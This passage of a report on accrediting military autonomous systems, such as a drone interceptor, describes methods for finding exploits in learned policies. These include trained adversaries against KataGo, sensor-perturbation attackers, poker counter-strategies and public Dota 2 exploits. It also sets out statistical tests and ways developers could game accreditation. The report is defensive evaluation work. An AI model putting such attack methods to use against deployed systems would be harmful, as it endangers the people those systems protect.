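Kaur adds that a search is informative only if it succeeds more often against bad systems than against acceptable ones. If it beats 90% of bad systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed search multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. If it beats 90% of bad systems and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed searches multiply those odds by only 7.6. The second case could arise if testers gave the opponent such good information about the system that hardly any system could resist it.

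### Planting known flaws

Nobody knows in advance whether a training run has a 5% or a 60% chance of finding an exploit, but testers can estimate it with an idea from software engineering. In mutation testing, engineers put small deliberate mistakes into copies of a program and count how many of them the tests catch. For an autonomous system, the procedure might be:

1. Make copies of the system and give each a different weakness, such as a failure to react to an aircraft approaching from below.
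2. Confirm that an opponent who knows about the weakness can win.
3. Have a separate team run its usual search on each copy without knowing what the weakness is.
4. Count how many searches find it.

If 6 of 20 searches find their planted flaws, the estimated success rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%. The chance that eight runs on the real system all miss an exploit could then be between 0.2% and 36%, so testers would want many more than 20 planted flaws.

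Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Few people would have thought to plant KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups. Testers could instead use old systems with known exploits. For instance, they could run their search from scratch on the 2022 version of KataGo and see how often it finds the cyclic attack. If a search method usually misses a known exploit in an old system, its failure to find one in a new system is weak evidence that none exists.

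### Exploits that only one run has found

When searches succeed, the pattern of repeated finds helps estimate how much is still undiscovered. The Good–Turing estimate, which biologists use for undiscovered species, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. Suppose 40 successful runs produce 25 examples of one exploit, 9 of another, and 6 exploits that appear once each. The chance that the next successful run finds a new exploit is then about 6/40, or 15%. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) addresses a similar problem in software and cites earlier work by Marcel Böhme that treats testing as the discovery of species.

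Two teams can also estimate the total number of exploits by comparing their findings, as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and recapturing animals. If one team finds ten exploits, another finds eight, and four are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8/4, or 20. This is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy exploits, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance.

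Either estimate depends on what counts as the same exploit. All nine successive Go attackers used rings. If all ring attacks count as one exploit, it was found more than once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of finding a new exploit is zero. If each size and shape of ring counts as a separate exploit, the estimate could be as high as 100%. The formula doesn't strictly apply because each attacker started from the previous one, but even with independent runs, the estimate would depend on how exploits are grouped. The formula also can't account for exploits like the gift attack if the search method has no realistic chance of finding them.

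### A test with 2,328 attackers

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tested each of its agents against 2,328 learned attackers, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. The agents control simulated bodies that walk, hop or run. The attackers only make small changes to what the agent observes, as if someone were tampering with its sensors, so the results may not carry over to opponents that manoeuvre and shoot. But they are good evidence of how much a search's failure depends on its settings.

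Andam and colleagues trained one type of attacker with 432 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, against agents with six different defences. For each defence, they listed the strongest 5% of combinations, or about 22. The lists overlapped little, so settings that worked well against one agent often failed against another. A tester who reuses settings from an earlier system could therefore mistake a badly tuned attacker for a robust system.

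The type of attacker mattered as well as the number. One of the walking agents scored 5,781 without an attacker. The table shows how far each type of attacker could reduce that score.

| Type of attacker | Number of attackers | Lowest score they caused |
|---|---|---|
| SA-RL, which learns to alter the observations directly | 600 | 4,701 |
| PA-AD, which picks a harmful action and alters the observations to induce it | 1,296 | 3,737 |
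| Robust SARSA, which learns to predict how well the agent's actions will turn out | 432 | 1,624 |

The smallest group did by far the most damage. A tester who used only the 600 SA-RL attackers would have concluded that the agent keeps over 80% of its score under attack, when it keeps less than 30% in the worst case.

Testing six training methods this way took about 8,300 hours of processor time for each type of body. A smaller search may sometimes be nearly as good. Andam and colleagues also tried 7 to 56 randomly chosen combinations of settings for Robust SARSA attackers against one kind of agent. None beat the strongest attacker from the full set of 432, but larger samples came closer.

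### Averaging over the worst attackers

An average over thousands of test results can hide one very damaging attacker, while the single worst result may be partly luck. Andam and colleagues use a compromise, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the agent's average score against the most damaging attackers, such as the worst 5%.

Suppose agent X scores 0 against 2 of 100 attackers and 100 against the other 98, while agent Y scores 80 against every attacker.

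| Measure | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attackers | 98 | 80 |
| Average over the worst 10% | 80 | 80 |
| Average over the worst 5% | 60 | 80 |
| Worst single attacker | 0 | 80 |

The percentage of attackers included in the average can decide which agent looks better. In one of Andam and colleagues' comparisons, their own method did better when they averaged over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, and a rival method did better when they included more. They recommend a small percentage where rare failures are unacceptable. For a military system, testers should choose the percentage when they set the pass threshold, before they see the results.

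A tail average also depends on how many weak attackers are in the set. If 1 of 20 attackers reduces the score to 0 and the rest leave it at 100, the average over the worst 5% is 0. Adding 80 harmless attackers raises that average to 80, although the system has not changed. The worst result stays at 0 regardless of how many harmless attackers are added, so a report that gives a tail average should also give the worst result.

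## Whether an exploit found in simulation matters for the fielded system

When a newly trained opponent wins 70% of simulated engagements, testers know that the system is weak in the simulator. An official deciding whether to field the system also needs to know whether a real enemy could find and use the same weakness. There are good reasons to doubt this. The opponent may have practised against the frozen system millions of times, which an enemy may be unable to do. It may also win by exploiting an error in the simulator's physics, or by flying in a way that no air force would accept.

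### How much access an enemy needs

Wang and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a copy of a system can query it as freely as their attackers queried KataGo. Anyone can run an open-source Go program, but a military aircraft's system is available only to its developers, its testers and anyone who captures or steals a working copy.

KataGo's history partly supports the sceptic. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their trained attackers did.

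An enemy without a copy of the system could still learn to exploit it by watching it. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) recorded poker programs at play, counted how often each program took each action in each type of situation, and calculated a best response to the resulting model. Against a program called PsOpti4, this response won 137 thousandths of a small bet per hand; the previous best was 75. They typically built the model from five million hands, though one million gave reasonable results. The recorded program also had to face an opponent that called and raised at random, because ordinary play revealed too few of its decisions. An air force will not observe a million engagements, but it could fly unusual manoeuvres near the system to see how it reacts.

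An attacker could also practise on a similar system. Wang and colleagues ran their KataGo attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, even though it was still predicting KataGo's replies. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs.

Some exploits do not carry over at all. Tseng and colleagues' gift attack, trained against the December 2023 version of KataGo, won no games against the 2022 version or their transformer program, even when those programs searched very little. In poker, a response designed to beat one program won 75 thousandths per hand from a near-identical program, compared with 106 for a response designed for that second program. Most responses lost to unrelated programs.

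Testers can measure how widely an exploit works by running it against earlier versions of the system and copies retrained from new random seeds. An enemy would probably need access to a particular version to find an exploit that beats only that one. If the exploit beats them all, an enemy could find it using an imitation of the system, and routine retraining is unlikely to remove it.

### Exploits that people can copy

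Finding the cyclic attack took a lot of computing, but a person could learn it from game records. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. An enemy may therefore need a copy of the system only until it finds an exploit, which it can then teach to pilots who have never had access to the system.

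Other attacks are harder for a person to copy. The same expert made the gift attack work against KataGo without search but failed when KataGo used 256 and 512 visits, although the trained attacker usually wins at 512. Tseng and colleagues think the attack requires steering KataGo's search more precisely than a person can. By contrast, the attack with the larger, oblong ring worked on the expert's third attempt, against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

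If a human pilot fails to reproduce the exploit, that shows only that human pilots may be unable to use it. An enemy drone could run the trained opponent's policy directly.

### Public matches against game-playing agents

Large numbers of people have tried to beat some older game-playing agents. One was an early one-on-one bot that OpenAI built for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five normally fight to destroy each other's base. *More on Dota 2* reports that visitors to a tournament played over 1,000 games against the bot, which a professional had called "unbeatable", and found three kinds of exploit. In one, the player got dozens of computer-controlled soldiers to chase them around the map until the bot's tower fell. OpenAI's explanation is that situations very different from those the bot had seen could confuse it.

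Its successor, OpenAI Five, controlled a whole team. OpenAI (2018) reports that in August 2018 the system won a best-of-three match against strong players but lost the third game, for which the audience had deliberately picked bad characters for it. An enemy may likewise be able to choose the circumstances of a fight as well as its own tactics.

OpenAI (2019) acknowledged that OpenAI Five and DeepMind's AlphaStar had both beaten good professionals in private before losing live matches to professionals. These losses are weak evidence of exploits, because the professionals may have played better. After Five's live defeats, OpenAI concluded in *The International 2018 Results* (2018) that Five needed more training, bug fixes and the removal of its last scripted logic.

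A later version, with eight times as much training, beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. The champions had tried to exploit its weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. OpenAI then let anyone play it for a weekend to learn how exploitable it was. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that it won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42.

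One team accounted for 10 of those 42 losses, which suggests that it had found something repeatable. This can't be seen from the bot's overall win rate of 99.4%. The public had also searched very little by the standards of machine learning. GamesBeat put all the human play at 10.7 years of game time, while OpenAI Five had trained on about 45,000 years, roughly 4,200 times as much.

### Evidence from physical systems

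The evidence from real aircraft is much thinner. Geles and colleagues raced their league-trained drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. In five one-on-one races, the autonomous drone always finished, while Schaepper completed 53% of the course on average. In four races against three autonomous drones, Schaepper completed 58% and the drones 92%. Schaepper had finished every solo time trial, and Geles and colleagues attribute Schaepper's crashes in the races to risks taken while trying to catch up.

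Schaepper found no exploit in nine races, but that is a very short search, and the aim was to win rather than to study the policy. A motion-capture system also gave the autonomous drones every competitor's position, so Schaepper could not hide or mislead their sensors. *MonoRace* (2026) describes a drone that used a single onboard camera to race against people, which is closer to field conditions, but those races also tested speed.

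No public account of a drone race or air-combat trial appears to describe a person or a new opponent repeatedly exploiting a learned policy in flight, or seriously trying to do so.

### Separating real exploits from simulator errors

An exploit can depend on the test set-up, as Wang and colleagues' early-pass attack shows. The attack relied on a scoring rule designed for computer Go. It won all 160 games in one test against KataGo without search, but only 15% of games when KataGo used 8 search visits per move, and it stopped working by 32 visits. A tester who had switched off search to save time would have reported a flaw that barely affects the program in normal use.

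For an autonomous aircraft, testers could check each exploit in stages:

1. Replay it many times against the exact version that will enter service, with the same hardware and time limits and slightly different starting conditions.
2. Replay it in a more detailed simulator, preferably one that another team built. Let the opponent train there briefly, because a small difference in timing can break an exploit that needs only a minor adjustment.
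3. Show the recordings to human pilots and have them try the exploit in a simulator.
4. Try the remaining exploits in live flight, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot.

Testers should also run some ordinary opponents through the same stages. If the system does worse against every opponent in the detailed simulator, the result may be due more to the new simulator than to the exploit.

At each stage, testers should record how many distinct exploits still work. If 25 exploits work in the first simulator and 5 of them still work in live flight, the survival rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 41%. This rate gives a rough estimate of how likely the next exploit found in that simulator is to work in live flight. It does not justify reducing the estimated danger by 80%, because an enemy needs only one exploit that works.

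An opponent that learned to exploit an error in the simulator's physics may have overlooked a real weakness, so testers should correct the simulator and train the opponent again. Replaying exploits in the real world also cannot reveal weaknesses that exist only there, because testers replay only exploits found in simulation.

A higher-fidelity simulation does not show whether a real enemy would behave like the trained opponent. Eliahu Niewood, the Air Force's head of studies and analysis, says the service plans to use AI to explore the enemy's options as well as its own, and warns that "adversaries may think differently than we do" (*How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, Losey, 2026). A real enemy could use similar tools and find tactics outside its doctrine.

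### How far an enemy must depart from doctrine

The restricted Nash response is a compromise between testing against the validated threat and testing against the worst case. Johanson and colleagues designed it for a poker player with an imperfect model of its opponent. The player might expect the opponent to follow the model in 75% of hands and do anything in the other 25%.

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the method as a game that begins with a random draw, which only the opponent sees. With probability p, the opponent must follow the model. Otherwise it plays freely. The player's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is the restricted Nash response, which is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

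To test a frozen system, testers can use the validated threat as the model and vary p. Let D be the threat model's score against the system and W the worst case. The enemy's average score is then:

p × D + (1 − p) × W

Johanson and colleagues proved that the free part of the enemy's play is an ordinary best response whatever the value of p, so testers need to train only one fresh opponent to cover every value. If the threat model wins 4% of engagements and the fresh opponent 70%, as in the earlier example, and the military will accept at most 10%, the system fails once the enemy departs from doctrine in more than (10 − 4)/(70 − 4), or about 9%, of engagements. If the fresh opponent won only 16%, the enemy would have to depart in more than half. Either threshold could be too high, because a better opponent might exist.

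The restricted Nash response shows whether developers could have built a better system. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, the enemy's doctrine is to throw paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. The table compares four players.

| Player (rock / paper / scissors) | Average score against doctrine | Worst-case average | Departures from doctrine at which it starts to lose |
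|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% / 60% | 0.10 | −0.40 | Above 20% of rounds |
| A third each | 0 | 0 | Never |
| 0% / 33% / 67% | 0.17 | −0.33 | Above 33% of rounds |
| Always scissors | 0.25 | −1 | Above 20% of rounds |

The third player is the restricted Nash response for any p between 67% and 89%, which includes the 75% in the poker example. It does better than the scissors-heavy player in the first row both against doctrine and in the worst case, so there is no reason to field the scissors-heavy player. The choice among the other three depends on how closely the enemy is likely to follow its doctrine.

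The random draw can also happen at every decision instead of once per engagement, as in Li and Huang's version. This better describes an enemy that mostly follows doctrine but sometimes does something unexpected. Suppose the enemy is free to depart from doctrine at 10% of its decisions. If an exploit needs one forbidden manoeuvre at any of ten moments, the enemy has a chance to use it in 65% of engagements. If it needs five forbidden manoeuvres in a row from a fixed moment, the figure is 0.001%. A single draw per engagement treats the two exploits alike. But with a draw at every decision, the opponent's best plan depends on p, so testers have to train a new opponent for each value.

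Both versions need a threat model that specifies what the enemy does in every situation, including ones that doctrine does not cover. Johanson and colleagues filled such gaps in their poker models by assuming that the program would call. Also, p measures only how often the enemy departs from doctrine, not how implausible the departure is or how much the enemy would lose by it. Testers still have to decide whether the free opponent may, for example, sacrifice its own aircraft.

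An enemy could use the same method to build an exploit from incomplete knowledge of the system. In the poker comparison above, the ordinary response won about 30% less than one designed for the near-identical program. The restricted response won 105 thousandths of a small bet, compared with 111 for a restricted response designed for that program. Keeping the exact version of a system secret may therefore offer little protection if the enemy has a similar version.

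## What an accreditation criterion would have to state

Official rules already cover some of what an accreditation criterion for learned opponents would need. But no public defence, standards or academic text appears to set a minimum coverage of opponents or a maximum exploitability as a condition for accepting a system.

The defence text closest to such a criterion is *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon. It recommends measuring the time, resources or number of encounters an adversary needs to work out a system's policy and find a tactic that reliably beats it. It suggests tracking this measure during development, as engineers do with reliability, but gives no pass mark. AIhub's *physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) recommends attacking safety-critical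 policies with trained opponents to get a lower bound on exploitability, but it also sets no limit. The think tank CNAS (2024) calls for independent red teams and specific tests of attacks on AI data and models.

A criterion has to separate whether officials may rely on the test from whether the system passed it. A large adequacy gap is a reason to reject the test, and a high worst case is a reason to reject the system. The table lists eight items that a criterion could contain.

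| Item | What the test plan would state | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted strategies | The enemy's equipment, sensors and rules, with tactics left open | Intelligence authorities already validate threat models; leaving tactics open is a proposal |
| Access and search budget | What the trainers of fresh opponents may use, and how much computing | Proposal |
| Runs and methods | How many independent runs, and by which methods | Official guidance recommends varied attacks; a required number is a proposal |
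| Detection rate | How many planted flaws the search must find | Proposal |
| Results | Each opponent's score, the worst score and the average of the worst few | Proposal |
| Coverage map | The descriptors, and which cells are filled or empty | The manual on testing AI asks how test data cover expected conditions; a map of opponents is a proposal |
| Threshold | The highest acceptable score and the required confidence | Official guidance asks for a documented risk tolerance; a limit on the worst case is a proposal |
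| Expiry | The changes that void the result | The manual on testing AI requires retest triggers, but excludes reinforcement learning |

### A test plan for an interceptor

Suppose an air force wants to field an uncrewed interceptor that guards an airfield against one attack drone at a time. An opponent's score is the share of engagements in which it reaches the airfield, and the air force will accept a score of at most 10%. The numbers in this example are invented.

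The plan first states what the attacker may do. It can fly at up to 60 metres a second, turn at up to 5 g, carry a small jammer and approach at any altitude from 20 to 2,000 metres. Its camera can see the interceptor only within 3 kilometres. It may also destroy itself. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) warns that learned policies will sacrifice their own forces for a higher final score, which a human commander might not accept. Such a sacrifice is realistic for a one-way attack drone, but a plan for a crewed bomber would need a different rule.

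The same paper warns that learning agents sometimes exploit loopholes in a simulator. In this example, nobody has checked the simulated radar below 20 metres, so the testers exclude those altitudes. A real enemy could still fly that low, so the approval has to list low flight as an untested condition.

The team that trains fresh opponents gets a copy of the frozen interceptor and may run it as often as the budget allows. Porter and colleagues advise assuming that an adversary will eventually obtain a copy of a system's network. During an engagement, though, the attacker receives only its own sensor data.

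The copy has to run on the same hardware and under the same time limits as in service. Rubin certified a card-playing agent in 10,000 games under the official time limit but ran the exploiters against versions that searched less, so the exploitability of the certified version is unknown.

The search budget is 1,000 GPU-days, split equally among 12 runs. Four runs train an attacker from scratch, four start from members of the test population, and four use an automated search over flight paths and jamming. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, suggests a similar use for a search tool that researchers had tested on automatic emergency braking. The tool would look for jamming or spoofing that makes an uncrewed aircraft fail, rather than for collisions.

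A separate group makes 20 copies of the interceptor and plants a different flaw in each. The search team runs its complete search on every copy and has to find at least 15 of the flaws. Finding 15 would show with 95% confidence that the search finds more than half of all flaws of the kind planted.

The interceptor passes if the most successful attacker gets through in no more than 84 of 1,000 new engagements. This shows with 95% confidence that the attacker's true success rate is below 10%. With only 100 engagements, an observed rate of 8% would be compatible with a true rate of about 14%.

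### The population results

The test population has 10 validated threat models and 30 learned attackers, 20 of which the developers have never seen. On average, these 40 opponents get through in 1.6% of engagements. The four most successful average 4.3%, and the best gets through in 58 of 1,000 new engagements, or 5.8%. The interceptor passes if judged only on these results.

The coverage map divides attackers by altitude (four bands), speed (three bands) and type of approach (direct, weaving or feinting), which gives 36 cells. The opponents fill 27 of them, or 75%, but some are so weak that any interceptor would beat them. If a cell counts only when its opponent can usually beat at least one of five older interceptors, coverage falls to 18 cells, or 50%. None of the nine cells below 100 metres has an opponent that meets this standard.

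The plan requires a reason for every empty cell instead of a minimum percentage of filled cells, because the search team can use a list of gaps to decide where to start.

Anne and colleagues offer another check on whether a population is demanding, which is to count the fewest opposing players needed to beat every member at least once. In their cat-and-mouse game, one mouse was typically enough to beat every cat in a set the algorithm had picked by behaviour, while sets picked by results typically required two. If one of the five older interceptors beat all 40 attackers, the testers would know that the population was too easy, even if its coverage map was full.

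### How the budget changes the verdict

The table shows what the testers would have concluded with different search budgets.

| Search budget | Planted flaws found | Most successful fresh attacker | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | – | Passes on population results |
| 10 GPU-days | 4 of 20 | 3.1% | No decision, because the search is too weak |
| 100 GPU-days | 16 of 20 | 7.9% | Passes |
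| 1,000 GPU-days | 19 of 20 | 46% | Fails |

With the full budget, one of the 12 runs produces an attacker that stays below 100 metres, waits for the interceptor to dive and then turns underneath it. This attacker gets through in 460 of 1,000 new engagements. The adequacy gap of the original population is therefore at least about 40 percentage points, so officials should not rely on the population results. Adding the new attacker to the population closes the known gap, and the interceptor then fails.

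The number of runs matters as well as the total budget. If the team had done only four of these 12 runs, chosen at random, it would have had a two-in-three chance of missing the attacker and passing the interceptor.

The 100-GPU-day search met the standard for planted flaws but missed the real one, because planted flaws can be easier to find. A good detection rate shows that a search can find some flaws, but not that its budget is large enough. The budget has to depend on what an enemy could do. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, 100 GPU-days cost $4,800 and 1,000 cost $48,000. An enemy that had captured an interceptor could afford either, so passing a 100-GPU-day search would not be very reassuring.

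If an enemy is unlikely to get a copy of the system, the number of engagements it can watch will limit it more than the price of computing. The plan could then also specify a smaller search that learns only from, say, 500 recorded engagements, and report both results.

Testers should also report how the attackers' scores rose during training. Rubin's attack on the card-playing program ByteRL reached a 90% win rate within the first 50 of its 250 training rounds. A system that can be beaten that early is at greater risk than one that is beaten only at the end of the training budget. The same attack peaked at 97.0% but averaged 90.1% over its last five evaluations, so the plan has to specify which version of an attacker counts. For a worst-case test, it makes sense to save the best version and replay it in new engagements.

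### Approving the interceptor for limited use

Failing the test does not have to end the programme. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They conclude that the evidence cannot support broad claims about how such systems behave, but that narrower claims, such as one about a bounded set of missions, are possible if the methods mature. They studied AI agents that plan and advise, not policies that fly aircraft, but narrowing the claim can also work for the interceptor.

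A limit on use protects the system only if the side using it controls the condition. Approving the interceptor only against attackers that fly above 100 metres would be useless, because the enemy chooses the altitude. The air force could instead approve the interceptor only for airfields with a gun that covers low approaches.

The testers would then have to treat the interceptor and the gun as one system and repeat the search, with attackers free to use any permitted altitude. An attacker might find a way to slip through as one weapon hands over to the other. Suppose the most successful new attacker gets through in 81 of 1,000 engagements. The officials can then approve the interceptor for airfields with that type of gun, and the approval could read roughly as follows:

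- Against a single attacker within the listed limits, no opponent trained with 1,000 GPU-days and a copy of the system got through more than 10% of the time.
- The result applies only to this version of the interceptor, together with this type of gun.
- Nobody has tested attacks below 20 metres or by several drones at once.

Porter and colleagues suggest a more gradual approach, which they compare to training doctors, for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. The military first fields the least risky capability under supervision, and the system records what it would have done with the riskier ones. The interceptor might start by patrolling and tracking, with a human deciding whether to attack. This would produce realistic data on weather, sensors and ordinary traffic, but it would reveal less about exploits, because an enemy has little reason to develop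 a tactic against an interceptor that is not yet shooting anything down.

### Would any complex system pass?

One objection is that a criterion based on exploitability would block every useful system. Trained opponents have beaten most of the strong game-playing agents described earlier. Porter and colleagues expect that any network complex enough to behave coherently will have some input that disrupts it. If they are right, every such network will fail a test that searches long enough.

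The objection holds against a requirement for zero exploitability, but the interceptor's criterion allows attackers a 10% success rate and fixes the search budget. Officials can also compare systems by the budget at which they fail. The interceptor in the example fails between 100 and 1,000 GPU-days, so a successor that withstood 10,000 would be an improvement even if a larger search could still beat it.

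They can also run the same search against the airfield's current defences. If a trained attacker gets past them in 70% of engagements, an interceptor that stops 54% of attacks may be worth having while developers work on a better one.

Porter and colleagues add that the speed of repair matters as much as the difficulty of the attack. Suppose an enemy gets every new version immediately and needs 30 days to find an exploit, and the air force then needs 90 days to retrain, retest and release a fix. The interceptor is vulnerable for 90 of every 120 days, or 75% of the time. If a fix takes only 10 days, the figure falls to 25%. A full new search could take longer than 10 days, so the air force may have to choose between a quick repair and a well-tested one.

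Porter and colleagues expect attackers to be faster than defenders, because a defender has to check that each change leaves the system's main functions intact. In the Go experiments, learning to stop a known attack took far less computing than finding a new one, but that comparison does not include the work of recertifying a changed system for military use.

For some systems, no restriction on use will make the risk acceptable. If an exploit turned the interceptor towards friendly aircraft, a 10% success rate would be far too high, and the gun would not help. The threshold therefore has to depend on the consequences of failure, with a separate and much lower limit for harm to friendly forces.

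### How developers could game the criterion

The simplest way to cheat is to train on the test opponents. Withholding them prevents this at first, but every failed test reveals something about them. If testers report that an attacker won with a low feint, the developer can train against low feints. Once the developer has seen an opponent's tactics, testers should move that opponent to the practice set and replace it with a new one.

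A developer can also submit many versions of the system and keep the one that passes. Suppose ten versions are all exploitable, and a search has a 90% chance of exposing each one. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This kind of selection can happen without any intention to cheat. Andam and colleagues chose the final settings for each defence based on the resulting agents' performance against the full set of learned attackers. They treated all the defences alike, but the worst-case scores they report are probably somewhat flattering.

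To prevent this, the developer should have to submit one frozen version, and the accreditation report should list every earlier version that testers examined. A version that passes after nine failures needs a new search with different starting points and more runs.

The developer might also propose a coverage map based on the attacker's colour and launch time, which opponents could fill without trying a new tactic. The testers should therefore choose the map's descriptors themselves, ideally with pilots and intelligence analysts, before seeing any results.

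Finally, the search can be weak. A developer who runs the search has no reason to tune the attackers well, and a developer who plants the flaws can make them obvious. The planted flaws should therefore come from a group that works for neither the developer nor the search team.

Testers could also make the opposite mistake and give the attacker so much information that nearly every interceptor would fail, so developers need a chance to challenge the permitted strategies before the test begins.

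### Safeguards and their costs

Several of the necessary safeguards already exist in US practice. Under its own guidance, DOT&E must agree to the test agency's accreditation plan before the agency carries it out. It would make sense to fix the budget, the number of runs, the descriptors and the threshold when the plan is agreed.

The Department of Defense's manual on testing AI calls for a "trusted agent" to help develop and maintain the test datasets. It also tells test organizations to seek contracts that give them access to trained models and training methods. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, so testers of the interceptor would have to negotiate this access themselves. Porter and colleagues report that developers' proprietary claims have turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for testers.

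Independent teams can find problems that earlier reviews miss. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes a team of experts who did a hazard analysis of an uncrewed aircraft with a neural-network controller, after the mandatory safety reviews but before the flight tests. The team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. It did not train any opponents, but the result supports paying for another examination by people who use a different method.

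In the interceptor example, the search for planted flaws would use the most computing. Running the full 12-run search on 20 flawed copies and the real system would take 21,000 GPU-days, or about $1 million at the assumed price. The team could cut the total to about 2,700 GPU-days by doing only one run on each flawed copy. But the team would then have to assume that the 12 runs on the real system succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely.

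Paying for computing may be less of a problem than finding people and time. According to the guidebook, adversarial testing needs staff and infrastructure, and repeated live tests wear out equipment. Withholding 20 learned attackers also leaves the interceptor with less practice.

The search team also has to protect its trained attackers as carefully as the interceptor's own software, because anyone who obtained one that beats the interceptor 46% of the time could use it against the interceptor. This secrecy makes it harder to involve outside researchers.

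### What would void the accreditation

The Department of Defense's manual on testing AI requires programme managers to set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding and to plan how they will monitor changes in the system's design or environment. For the interceptor, the triggers could be the following.

| Change | What no longer holds | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain, compress or convert the policy | All results for the old version | Replay every known exploit, then run a full new search |
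| Engineers change the simulator | All scores from the old simulator | Replay every opponent and retrain the most successful ones |
| The enemy gets a faster drone or a better sensor | The list of permitted strategies | Run a new search within the wider limits |
| An enemy captures an interceptor | Any assumption that access is limited | Run a search with full access, unless the plan already included one |
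| A set date passes | The assumption that the search was as good as an enemy's | Run a new search with current methods |

Testers should always replay known exploits first, because this takes little time. Porter and colleagues also recommend checking how well attacks on old versions work on later ones. If any old exploit still works, the testers can stop and send the interceptor back. If none work, they still need to search for new ones, since the Go program KataGo learned to stop known attacks and then lost to new ones.

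A small change should not always require the full budget. If engineers fix a display that has no connection to the flight software, the testers only need to confirm that the policy and its timing are unchanged. The plan should specify who decides whether a change is small, because a developer facing a long retest will be inclined to say that it is.

Richard and colleagues recommend that every expiry condition have a named owner. This matters most for changes outside the programme. The developer knows when it has retrained the interceptor, but may never hear that an enemy has recovered one from a crash site. One office should therefore track every lost interceptor and treat any unaccounted for as captured.
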